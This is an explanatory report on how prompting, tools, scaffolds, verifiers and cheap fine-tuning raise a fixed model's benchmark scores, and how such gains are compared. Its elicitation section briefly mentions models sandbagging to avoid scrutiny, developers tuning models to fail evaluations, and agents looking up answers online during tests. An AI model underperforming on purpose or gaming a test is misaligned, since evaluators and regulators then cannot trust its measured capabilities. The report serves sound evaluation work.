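# How much post-training enhancements can raise a model's measured capability

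## What can raise a model's score without retraining it?

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a player can work out the rules of small puzzle games. OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it when the testers ran the model through their standard program. It scored 99.9% with a second program that handles the model's memory differently, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

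The model itself did not change between the two results. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn a piece of text into a prediction of what comes next. The model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Developers set the weights in stages. In pre-training, the stage that takes the most computation for most models, the model learns patterns from an enormous body of data. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a smaller set of examples to suit it to one task or make it more useful in general.

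A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. To run one, a tester must choose many settings that are not part of the model's weights, including the wording of the prompt (the text that goes into the model), the token budget (how much text the model may read and write on one task) and the number of tries. Many recent benchmarks test agents, models that pursue a goal over many steps and use tools such as a web browser or a command line. An agent also needs a scaffold, which many sources call a "harness". This is the program around the model that gives it tools, manages its memory and controls when it stops.

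A score therefore belongs to a model together with a setup. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, puts the point bluntly: a capability claim that leaves out the setup "is really just a claim about a testing configuration". Some parts of a setup matter much more than others. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, compared public programs for administering GPQA-Diamond, a science test of 198 multiple-choice questions. The programs differed in their prompts and in how much randomness they allowed in the answers. When Epoch AI varied these settings for one open model, its average score moved between 74% and 80%, which is within chance for so short a test. On tau-bench, where a second model plays the part of a user, the developer MiniMax reported a difference of 23 percentage points between two programming interfaces to its own model. (A percentage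 point is the unit of difference between two percentages, so going from 30% to 38% is a gain of 8 points.)

The scaffold can also do part of the task. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes setups ranging from those where the scaffold performs every critical step and the model fills in templates to those where the model does everything. Heavy scaffolding gave the highest average scores and hid the differences between models.

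### Five families of enhancement

A post-training enhancement is any technique that raises a finished model's performance without a new large training run. The term comes from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), which sorts the techniques into five families.

Prompting changes only the model's input. Language models usually process text in one direction, so they handle the early words of a question without access to the later ones. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, addressed this by sending the whole prompt twice. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, this improved accuracy significantly in 47 of 70 pairings of model and benchmark and lowered it significantly in none. The largest gains came on tasks designed to show the effect. In one, which asked for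 the 25th name in a list of 50, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 21% to 97%. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not help, so the extra length was not the cause.

A model can use tools for tasks it does badly. Toolformer, one of the systems in the survey by Davidson and colleagues, is a model with 6.7 billion weights that was fine-tuned to call a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and a few other tools. It outperformed GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on benchmarks of arithmetic, factual knowledge and questions about dates.

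Scaffolding organises a model's work. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents. Seven rely mainly on a loop in which the model reasons, takes an action, sees the result and continues. Many add further loops, such as one that runs the software's tests and returns the errors to the model for repair. A scaffold also has to handle conversations that grow longer than the model can take in at once. It may drop the oldest messages or use compaction, which means summarising the conversation so that the model can continue without losing what it learned. Davidson and colleagues give an example of the gains from scaffolding. They cite Parsel, which makes a model split a programming problem into separate functions, write versions of each and test the combinations. Models using Parsel had a pass rate 75% higher, in relative terms, than models that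 wrote whole programs directly.

A fourth family of methods generates several answers and chooses among them. These methods can choose by majority vote or use a verifier, which is a test, program or second model that separates good answers from bad ones. METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, built an agent that proposed eight actions at every step. METR trained a second model on 8,947 human ratings to pick one. Researchers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. A perfect verifier would achieve this score, but real verifiers fall short of it.

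Cheap fine-tuning is the only family of enhancements that always changes the model's weights. In narrow fine-tuning, someone trains the finished model briefly on examples of one kind of task. The quality of the examples matters a lot, and the model can supply some of them. In one project that Davidson and colleagues review, models wrote programming puzzles with solutions, a program checked the solutions, and the researchers trained on the correct ones. Examples can also come from a stronger model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples.

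The families overlap, since Toolformer needed fine-tuning before it could use its tools, and people often combine them. They differ in when the bill arrives. These are estimates by Davidson and colleagues, drawn from published results:

| Enhancement | One-time cost, as a share of the original training compute | Cost of each use, as a multiple of the plain model's |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model to think "step by step" | none | 10 |
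| Toolformer | about 0.1% | 1 |
| LATS, a scaffold for agents, on a coding test | none | about 80 |
| A verifier that picks from 100 solutions | about 0.05% | 200 |
| Fine-tuning on self-written, checked puzzles | about 0.04% | 1 |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned science and maths text | about 10% | 1 |

The last row is an outlier. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training, so many people who could never train such a model could fine-tune one. To compare benefits across tests, the same survey used the compute-equivalent gain (CEG), the factor by which training compute would have to grow to raise a score as much as the enhancement does.

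### Two uses of the word "post-training"

In 2023 Davidson and colleagues counted everything after pre-training as an enhancement, including the fine-tuning that turned raw models into assistants that follow instructions. Laboratories now use "post-training" for a stage of development before release. Much of that stage is reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards a model for good outputs and penalises it for bad ones.

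According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), developers once used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. That began to change around September 2024 with reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to think at length before they answer. Post-training can now take up most of the compute. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, built its model Composer 2.5 from an open model, Kimi K2.5, and reports that 85% of the compute went into the additional training.

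A training run of that size produces a new model, so its effect does not count as an enhancement of the old one. Post-training enhancements are additions to a released model: a better prompt, a tool, a scaffold, more attempts or a short fine-tuning run.

The boundary moves over time because developers train earlier enhancements into newer models. Asking a model to think step by step was once a prompting technique, but reasoning models now do it without being asked. Leviathan and colleagues observe that these models also often learn to repeat parts of the user's request, which is similar to the technique their paper recommends.

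### The elicitation gap depends on the starting point

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can on a test. The elicitation gap is the difference between a reported score and the best score the same model could reach with plausible further effort. Nobody can observe that best score directly, so researchers can only try to raise the reported score and see how much it rises. The increase depends heavily on how much elicitation the model has already had.

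METR's 2024 experiment shows this most clearly, because it followed one model, GPT-4, through successive stages. It tested each version on 195 tasks in programming, web research, estimation and similar work, with a budget of 500,000 tokens per task. The raw pretrained model succeeded on 5% of the tasks in a simple scaffold. The version OpenAI released in June 2023, which had been trained further, reached 30% in much the same scaffold. METR then added better tools, better prompts and the verifier that chose among eight actions, which raised the score to 38%. This final score was at least 33 points above the raw model's and about 8 points above the released version's, though the 8-point gain was within the margin of error.

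METR spent only a day or two on prompting the raw model, so 5% probably understates what it could do. METR also thought that a different set of techniques, or full access to the weights, might have raised the upper figure. Still, the experiment supports METR's tentative conclusion that a model is hard to improve dramatically once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent. Two popular open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simple one with the same model, so a more elaborate scaffold does not guarantee a higher score.

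Step-by-step reasoning similarly shrinks the gap. When Leviathan and colleagues told the models to reason before answering, sending the prompt twice made no significant difference in 22 of 28 comparisons, helped in five and hurt in one. A good scaffold can also reduce the benefit of other enhancements. On ARC-AGI-3, letting GPT-6 Astra reason more made a large difference in the standard program but hardly any in the better one, where the score was already near its ceiling.

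Stronger models also often seem to gain less from a better scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, collected scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. GPT-4o scored between 23.2% and 38.8% depending on the scaffold, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. The Claude range mixes two versions of the model, so the effect of the scaffold alone is uncertain.

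More capable models are not always less sensitive to the scaffold. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) predicted before running the experiment that they would be, but the results contradicted this. On the harder of two levels of GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's score varied by 28 points across three scaffolds, after excluding runs with a known technical fault. This was more than the variation for the two smaller Claude models. However, reasoning was switched off for every model, so Opus started from well below its usual level. A scaffold's effect seems to depend on how much of the help it offers is already provided by the model's training or setup, and general capability is only a rough guide to that.

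### Who needs the number, and why a score is usually a lower bound

Safety evaluators need elicitation because they want to know what a determined person could do with a model. In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) points out that thieves or lab employees could fine-tune a model, and that the many users of a widely available model will try approaches no tester thought of. A developer might also have adjusted a model to fail the particular tasks in an evaluation while keeping the underlying ability, and active elicitation makes this harder to get away with. Outside evaluators now get some help with the setup. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied a guide to setting up its Codex harness.

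A model can cross a capability threshold after its release, which is a problem for regulators and for companies whose safety policies set such thresholds. Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", so that protective measures begin below the level of capability considered dangerous. The size of the buffer should depend on the size of the gap. Forecasters have a related problem. Some extrapolate the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given reliability, usually 50%. Starace warns that differences in the quality of the scaffolds used for the measurements carry over into the forecast.

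Buyers mostly want to know which model will work best for them. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI advises people comparing models to rely on tests that use the same settings as its own products. OpenAI stands to benefit from this advice, but it is sensible for customers who will use those products. Epoch AI says that one standard scaffold is usually enough for comparing models, but that finding out the most a model can do requires the leading products.

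All these readers can usually treat a published score as a lower bound. A success under fair conditions shows that the model can solve the task in at least one setup, but a failure is much harder to interpret. METR's guidelines separate "real" failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, from "spurious" ones that a small fix would remove. For example, a bug may have cut off the instructions, or the model may have refused on ethical grounds or submitted its answer unchecked with most of its token budget unused. A model may also sandbag, meaning that it performs below its ability in a way that helps it avoid scrutiny. Careful testers take these limits into account when they report results. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested larger token budgets in one simple scaffold and presents its results as a "conservative lower bound". For GPT-5.6,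 OpenAI reports a curve across levels of reasoning effort instead of a single score.

A score can also be too high. If the benchmark's questions were in the training data, a problem known as data contamination, the model may reproduce answers it could not have worked out. Under METR's guidelines, long verbatim passages from existing solutions count as evidence of memorisation. An agent with web access can also find the answers during the test, so evaluators have to keep updating their lists of blocked sites, according to Epoch AI.

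Elicitation risks overfitting, because anyone who keeps adjusting a prompt or scaffold while watching the score will end up fitting it to those particular tasks. METR's remedy is to do all the tuning on one set of tasks and measure the score on held-out tasks, which nobody used while building or tuning the prompt, scaffold or model. If the model does much better on the first set, part of the apparent gain probably came from overfitting.

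## How can gains on different tests be put on one scale?

Ten percentage points on one benchmark can represent much more progress than ten on another, because scores don't rise evenly as models improve. A weak model scores close to zero on a hard test, and moderate improvements hardly change that. Its score climbs quickly once it can answer a good share of the questions, then levels off when only the hardest questions and a few faulty ones remain. A graph of score against ability is therefore roughly S-shaped.

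The steepness of the curve depends on the mix of questions. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a test whose questions are all about equally hard is very sensitive to differences in ability near that level and insensitive elsewhere. A test with a wide spread of difficulty is less sensitive but works over a wider range of ability.

Epoch AI estimates this steepness for each benchmark in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one capability score per model. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two equally difficult benchmarks, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) and ARC-AGI (visual puzzles). When a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises 20 points on WeirdML, from 39% to 59%, and 47 points on ARC-AGI, from 25% to 72%.

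### Training compute as a common currency

Davidson and colleagues looked for a unit that would work on any test and settled on training compute, because models trained with more compute usually do better across a wide range of tasks. They calculate the compute-equivalent gain in four steps:

1. Train a model with an amount of compute C and measure its score, p, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the score, p*, of a model trained with the same compute C and given the enhancement.
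3. Estimate C', the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*.
4. Divide. The CEG is C'/C.

The definition assumes efficient training throughout, so that C is the smallest amount of compute that could have produced the score p.

Step 3 is difficult because nobody trains a new large model just to find C'. If scores are available for several sizes of model, a researcher can fit a curve to them and read off C'. Suppose an enhancement adds 15 points on a test where scores rise by 20 points for every tenfold increase in training compute. The CEG is then 10^(15/20), or about 5.6. On a test where scores rise by only 10 points per tenfold increase, the same 15-point gain gives a CEG of 10^(15/10), or about 32.

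The enhancement did equally well in both cases, but its CEG is larger in the second because more training helps less there. On a test where extra training barely helps, even a small gain has an enormous CEG, and if larger models score lower than smaller ones, the calculation doesn't work. A high CEG can therefore mean either that the technique is powerful or that scaling does little to improve scores on that test.

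Most papers that introduce an enhancement report results for only two or three model sizes, too few to fit a good curve. Davidson and colleagues therefore often looked for a small model with the enhancement that beat a larger model without it. For example, Toolformer took about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations to train, and GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³, roughly 20 times as many. Toolformer scored higher on some tests, and GPT-3 would have needed more training to match it, so the CEG on those tests is above 20. This method gives only a lower bound, which depends on which models the original researchers tested.

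The two methods can give very different estimates. Minerva is a version of Google's PaLM model fine-tuned on carefully cleaned scientific text. The smallest Minerva beat the largest PaLM on MATH, a set of competition problems, which implies a CEG above 67. A fitted curve gave 1,700 for the same result, and 1.2 million when Minerva also took a majority vote among many answers. Davidson and colleagues considered some of these fitted figures implausibly high.

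### What the 2023 review found

The estimates below come from models that were current between about 2020 and 2023.

| Enhancement | CEG | Comparison behind the estimate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | from 1 (no gain) on translation to above 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | 6.7 billion weights with tools against 175 billion without | about 0.1% of training compute |
| WebGPT, a GPT-3 fine-tuned to use a web browser | above 13 on long-form questions | eight times more fine-tuning data against a model 13 times larger | about 0.01% of training compute |
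| Chain of thought (asking for step-by-step reasoning) | above 9 on many tests | PaLM with 62 billion weights against 540 billion | 10 times the plain model's cost per use |
| LATS, an agent scaffold | above 10 on short programming problems | GPT-3.5 in the scaffold against GPT-4 with a basic prompt | about 80 times the cost per use |
| Verification of 100 solutions | above 26 on school mathematics | GPT-3 with 6 billion weights against 175 billion | about 0.05% of training compute and 200 times the cost per use |
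| InstructGPT, a GPT-3 trained to follow instructions | from 1 on many language tests to above 3,900 on following instructions | human preferences between answers from models of different sizes | about 0.3% of training compute |

Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues could measure had a CEG above 5, and many were above 20. Fine-tuning usually took less than 1% of the original training compute, so a small team could get an improvement that would otherwise have required a training run several times larger.

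The range within each row is as important as the highest figure. InstructGPT's figure of 3,900 comes from human judges comparing answers, which is the kind of comparison its developers had trained it to win. Its CEG was above 130 on the language tests where it improved most, which covered truthfulness and summarising, but it showed little or no gain on many others. Developers now do this training before release, so the gains from it are a poor guide to what an outsider could add to a finished model.

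### How far to trust the estimates

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and list many of the problems themselves. The choice of models can matter a lot, as chain of thought shows. The figure of 9 comes from PaLM, whose largest version had too little training data for its size. A properly trained large model would have scored higher, which would have made the gain from the step-by-step prompt look smaller. The same team repeated the calculation with newer Anthropic models and got between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight tests. Part of the drop was probably because most of the tests involved less mathematics.

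The eighth test, a set of algebra problems, gave a meaningless CEG of 0.05 because, without the prompt, the larger model did worse than the smaller one. Yet the prompt raised the larger model's score by more than 10 points, which would normally count as a useful gain.

Selection probably inflates the estimates further. Researchers tend to publish techniques that work and to test them where they work best, and Davidson and colleagues usually kept the highest CEG that the available pairs of models supported on each benchmark. CEG also cannot measure some of the gains from agents. A bare language model cannot browse the web or run a program, so no amount of training compute would let it match an agent on a task that requires those actions. The review gives no CEG for several scaffolds, either for this reason or for lack of data.

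A CEG measured on a small model may not hold for a large one either. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) therefore defines the CEG as a function of training compute instead of a single number. It compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer's advantage grew from 6.3 times at 10¹⁵ training operations to 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶.

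The gain from an enhancement can also depend on the model's scale. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) fitted separate curves for models with and without two techniques, chain of thought and majority voting. The benefit of chain of thought depended much more strongly on scale than the benefit of adding a majority vote. An estimate from a 2022 model could therefore be too low for one technique and about right for another.

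The largest gap in the evidence is how techniques combine. If two techniques each have a CEG of 10, using both might give anything from 10 to 100, or more if each makes the other work better. AlphaCode's developers added six techniques one at a time to a version of their programming-contest system with a billion weights. The solve rate rose from 6.7% to 12.2%, but two techniques produced almost all of the increase, and three lowered the score slightly when added. Together, the six had a CEG of about 6. Davidson and colleagues suspect that returns generally diminish as techniques are added, though few studies report both separate and combined effects.

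### Reasoning training: a later and larger case

The best-known later estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), which calculates how much more pre-training GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores and training compute of OpenAI's earlier models, then read off the compute that corresponded to o1's score. On GPQA-Diamond, the science test, this was about 9 times GPT-4o's compute. Across three tests and several pairs of models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10.

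Epoch AI thinks the reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the compute. But o1 also writes far more text before it answers, so the comparison reflects both a better model and a bigger token budget. To separate these effects, Epoch AI used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking, and assumed that it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training. On that assumption, training and thinking time contributed about equally. Since these gains multiply, a tenfold total gain would consist of a roughly threefold gain from each. Only the gain from thinking time resembles a post-training enhancement, because a user can switch extended thinking on after release, but doing so multiplied the amount of text by 10 to 20.

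These estimates share the weaknesses of the earlier ones. OpenAI has not confirmed which model o1 was based on, and the curves are drawn from only a handful of models. The tests also favoured reasoning models, because two of the three were in mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train on the results. Across Epoch AI's wider collection of benchmarks, about 10% showed essentially no improvement from reasoning, while most of the others improved by more than 5 points. A CEG of 10 is therefore reasonable for early reasoning models on mathematics and science questions, but too high for some other work.

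### What a factor of ten in compute is worth

A CEG of 10 is easier to interpret if you know how quickly developers would get the same improvement anyway. Researchers call this algorithmic progress and measure it as the yearly fall in the training compute needed for a given level of capability. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates, all of a roughly threefold or fourfold fall per year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) found a fall of about sixfold, with a range from 1 to 50 depending on which family of models was used for calibration. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, arrives at 60 by tracking the model that reached each level of capability with the least training compute.

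By Ho and colleagues' central estimate, an enhancement with a CEG of 6 equals about one year of progress in training methods. If training methods became 50 times more efficient each year, the same enhancement would equal between five and six months of progress.

Companies also need different amounts of compute to reach the same capability. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that these amounts differ by up to 61 times. A CEG calculated with one company's models therefore cannot be applied to another's without adjustment.

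None of these studies isolates progress in post-training. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) says this is because developers publish too little about the compute they spend on it. Its best guess for progress across all training is tenfold a year, with an 80% range of twofold to 50-fold. For post-training alone, it lists threefold a year, a figure from Anthropic's safety policy that Anthropic calls an informal estimate and does not explain.

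Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, avoid the problem by estimating scores directly. They used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the accuracy that the best-performing models reached on six benchmarks for each amount of pre-training compute. They then checked whether this upper boundary, fitted to earlier models, still held for later ones. It held on four benchmarks, with an error below 2%, but kept rising in mathematical reasoning. Post-training improvements seem to have raised the boundary a good deal in mathematics and much less on most of the other tests, at least for models with the same amount of pre-training.

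### Other units

Logits are the simplest alternative to percentage points. The logit of a score p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), the ratio of successes to failures. A rise from 30% to 38% is a gain of 0.36 logits, while a rise from 90% to 98% is a gain of 1.7, because the second removes four fifths of the remaining errors. Logits are convenient for regressions on leaderboard data because they correct for the flattening of the curve near 0% and 100%, but they do not correct for differences in steepness between benchmarks.

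The ECI puts gains on one scale by dividing the change in logits by each benchmark's slope. A gain of 15 percentage points, from 40% to 55%, is 0.61 in logits. That is about 7.6 ECI points on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, and about 2.9 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. Epoch AI reports that the highest ECI of any model has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, the gain on WeirdML equals between six and seven months of progress at the frontier, and the gain on ARC-AGI equals between two and three.

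The numbers on this scale have no meaning by themselves. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that the index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and that equal distances should in theory represent equally impressive improvements. A bigger problem is that the index measures general capability, whereas many enhancements help with one kind of task. A calculator might raise an arithmetic score by the equivalent of 8 ECI points and leave every other score unchanged. To give an enhanced model a proper ECI, a tester would have to run the same setup on at least four benchmarks, the minimum Epoch AI requires. The index also reflects differences in setup, because it draws on outside leaderboards that often use different scaffolds for different models.

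Time horizons are easier to picture. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports them for 50% and 80% reliability. An enhancement that doubles the 50% horizon lets the agent handle tasks twice as long with the same reliability. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that neither Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 nor Codex with GPT-5 gave a longer horizon than METR's default scaffolds. Measuring a time horizon requires a large set of tasks with known human times, and METR's are all software tasks, so the unit is not much use for enhancements in fields such as medicine or law.

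The CEG can be roughly converted to and from these units. Ho and colleagues found that capability rises linearly with the log of training compute, and that the log of the time horizon rises linearly with capability. Together, their two fits imply that ten times more training compute goes with a time horizon about four times as long, or 2.8 to 5.5 times as long when each of the three model families in their calibration is taken separately. When the ECI was launched, a doubling of the time horizon corresponded to about 5 points, so a CEG of 10 (about two doublings) would be worth roughly 10 ECI points. These conversions describe differences between whole models, so we can infer little from them about an enhancement that improves only one skill. The families used for calibration were also all versions of Meta's Llama released before reasoning models.

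Cost at equal accuracy is the most practical unit for a buyer, who can look for the cheapest combination of model and setup that reaches 80% on the relevant tasks. It also includes the cost of each use, which the CEG leaves out. LATS had a CEG above 10 but multiplied the cost of every answer by about 80. That cost is trivial compared with training a larger model if someone only wants to show once that a model can do something dangerous, but it would probably make the scaffold too expensive for a company that answers millions of questions a day. The same applies to gains from repeated attempts, whose cost is not included in a pass@k score.

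Prices change too quickly for such comparisons to last. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites estimates that the price of a fixed level of capability falls by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the benchmark and the level. Better algorithms account for only part of this fall. Hardware also improves, companies change their margins, and developers spend more on training to make smaller models that are cheaper to run. The paper also cites an earlier estimate that cutting compute per use tenfold takes 10 to 100 times more training compute.

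A reader can recalculate any of these units from the two raw scores, the setups that produced them and the cost per task. Without those, a converted figure is very hard to check. For example, a CEG of 30 could correspond to a gain of 45 points on a test where training compute helps a lot, or 3 points on one where it hardly helps.

### An attempt to forecast future gains

If enhancements keep improving, a model whose weights are public will become more capable for years after its release. Lifland, Becker and Campos (2024), in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, tried to estimate how fast this happens. They did the work for SaferAI, which assesses the risks of AI models, and present it as rough preparation for experiments.

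They began with the estimates by Davidson and colleagues, added more techniques, and lowered most figures to reflect an imagined "average task". They chose 3 for chain of thought, between the original 9 and the later estimates of about 1.5. Within each family of techniques, they guessed how much each technique would add to those before it. To combine the five families, they ranked them by CEG and counted the largest in full. They raised the second to the power of 0.6, the third to the power of 0.6², and so on, so that each successive family contributed less.

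With the figures in their table, this formula gives a total CEG of about 45,000 for all techniques known by late 2023. Simple multiplication would have given nearly a billion. Lifland and colleagues had to guess the value of 0.6, and they regard 0.3 and 0.8 as defensible too. Using 0.3 lowers the total to about 1,200, and using 0.8 raises it to more than 2 million.

On HotpotQA, a test whose questions require several facts, LATS was expected to make ReAct, a simpler scaffold, redundant. ReAct alone had a compute-equivalent gain of about 4 and LATS alone about 400, but together they reached about 1,850, slightly more than the product of the two. These figures assume that a tenfold increase in compute adds about 15 points, an estimate based on a comparison of just two models.

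Lifland and colleagues plotted the total CEG against the dates of the techniques and found that it grew about tenfold, or one order of magnitude, a year. Other plausible assumptions about how techniques combine gave 0.6 to 1.6 orders of magnitude, or roughly 4 to 40 times a year. They ask readers not to take the central number too seriously. Some of the growth came from techniques that simply used more compute on each question, which inflated the estimate. They had also surely missed some techniques, which lowered it, and they expected the two errors roughly to cancel.

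The trend is unlikely to continue indefinitely for any one model. Lifland and colleagues doubt that any set of enhancements could make GPT-2, a small model from 2019, as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming, and they conclude that the CEG for that task must stay below 10,000. Their total for the average task already exceeds that, which suggests that the formula overstates what a single model can gain. They recommend that later forecasts mostly track raw scores as researchers add different combinations of enhancements to a fixed base model.

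## How much does the scaffold change an agent's score?

In 2026, researchers ran many experiments that kept a model fixed and changed only its scaffold. The differences in score ranged from nothing measurable to almost 50 percentage points. Much of the disagreement has ordinary causes, such as comparing against a weak scaffold or testing on too few tasks.

### What happens at each step

An agent works in a loop. Going by the definition in *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of scaffolds on medical tasks, one turn goes like this:

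1. The scaffold assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, descriptions of the tools and some or all of the history so far.
2. The model replies, usually with a request to use a tool, such as running a command.
3. The scaffold runs the tool and adds the result to the history.
4. The scaffold checks whether the model has submitted an answer or reached a limit on steps, time or tokens. If not, the loop starts again.

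ReAct, short for "reason and act", adds almost nothing to this. Other designs give the model several roles, each with its own instructions. In a planner-then-executor scaffold, the model first writes a plan without using any tools, then receives the plan in a fresh prompt and carries it out. A planner-actor-rater scaffold adds a reviewer that can ask for revisions. METR's Triframe goes through a similar process before every action. One call to the model gives strategic advice, several propose actions, and several more compare the proposals. The scaffold then carries out only the winning action.

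The best-known commercial products are closer to ReAct than to Triframe. METR describes Codex as a simple loop with a more sophisticated tool for editing files, and Claude Code as a loop whose main agent can start subagents to search code or plan the next steps. Both use much more elaborate prompts than METR's scaffolds, and their developers have optimised them for their own models. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured the instructions and tool descriptions that coding scaffolds send with every step. These totalled about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode, an open-source alternative, and 800 in mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model little more than a command line.

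### Large gaps on GAIA, small ones on coding tasks

Starace compared three scaffolds (ReAct, planner-actor-rater and planner-then-executor) by having five models attempt 139 GAIA questions three times with each. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with planner-actor-rater, a 28-point gap. The gap between the best and worst scaffolds on those questions was 17 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6 for GPT-5.5. The best scaffold also varied by model. The planner-then-executor design gave Gemini its highest score on the harder questions (86%), but it gave Claude Haiku 4.5 its lowest score on the easier ones (23%).

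Two problems make the 28-point gap less certain. ReAct had different tools from the other two scaffolds, with a full web browser in place of a search tool and no text editor, which may partly explain why Opus scored lower with it. Only 5,907 of the 6,255 planned runs finished, mainly because of a software fault that affected the Claude models. Counting the runs with this fault as failures, instead of leaving them out, reduces the gap to 14 points.

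*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found much smaller differences on command-line tasks. The study ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on the same 50 tasks. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% in Goose and 50% in both OpenCode and OpenHands. MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% in Goose and 46% in each of the others, a difference at the edge of what chance could produce. But the study gave all three scaffolds largely the same system prompt, which probably made them more alike than they are in ordinary use.

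In its time-horizon test, METR also found no significant difference between Claude Code and ReAct, or between Codex and Triframe. When METR repeatedly drew random samples from its results to estimate the uncertainty, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Quadrupling Claude Code's budget to 32 million tokens barely changed the result.

METR's tasks may not suit these products, which people mostly use interactively. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering more help, although there was no user to respond. METR also thinks its adaptations of both products could do moderately better with minor changes, and that OpenAI's specialised GPT-5-Codex model might have made better use of Codex.

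### Two runs of the same setup also differ

An agent may take a different route each time it attempts a task and get a different result. Liu and Han cite a study in which the scores from ten runs of one unchanged setup on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task version of SWE-bench, differed by up to 6 points. Most comparisons of scaffolds run each setup only once, so they cannot separate the scaffold's effect from this variation.

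Liu and Han compared the effect of switching scaffolds with the variation between repeat runs. They tested seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and ran every model again in at least one of these scaffolds. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of 13% of tasks in the median comparison. Rerunning the same scaffold also changed 13%, while switching models changed 26%. Most of the changes cancelled out, so total scores changed less.

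No scaffold led consistently. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 tasks in Claude Code, its developer's own scaffold, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. Four of the models also attempted a set of 445 tasks. Eight of the 12 comparisons on that set were precise enough to rule out a difference of more than 5 points.

Few published comparisons are this precise. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks detects a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. A test with 445 tasks detects a 5-point difference about four times in five. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* reports an extreme case with 15 customer-service tasks, in which GPT-4o's score varied by 27 points across scaffolds, a difference of four tasks. Rerunning Claude Sonnet on the same test with nothing changed moved its score by 13 points.

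Real differences between scaffolds remain in larger samples, but most are modest. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open models in three scaffolds on 642 coding tasks. Only the model Inkling showed a larger difference, scoring 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in the Pi scaffold than in the other two.

### Where the large gaps come from

Public leaderboards show bigger gaps. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected several in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, and the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* took others from the official leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks.

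| Model | Benchmark | Lower score | Higher score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 33.9% in mini-SWE-agent | 49.6% in Codex | *From Question Answering to Task Completion* |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 52.1% in one scaffold | 57.8% in another | Vats and Golev |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 45.9% in the standard SEAL scaffold | 55.4% in Claude Code | Zhang and colleagues |
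| Grok 4 | SWE-bench Verified | 58.6% in SWE-agent | 72–75% in its developer's own scaffold | Zhang and colleagues |
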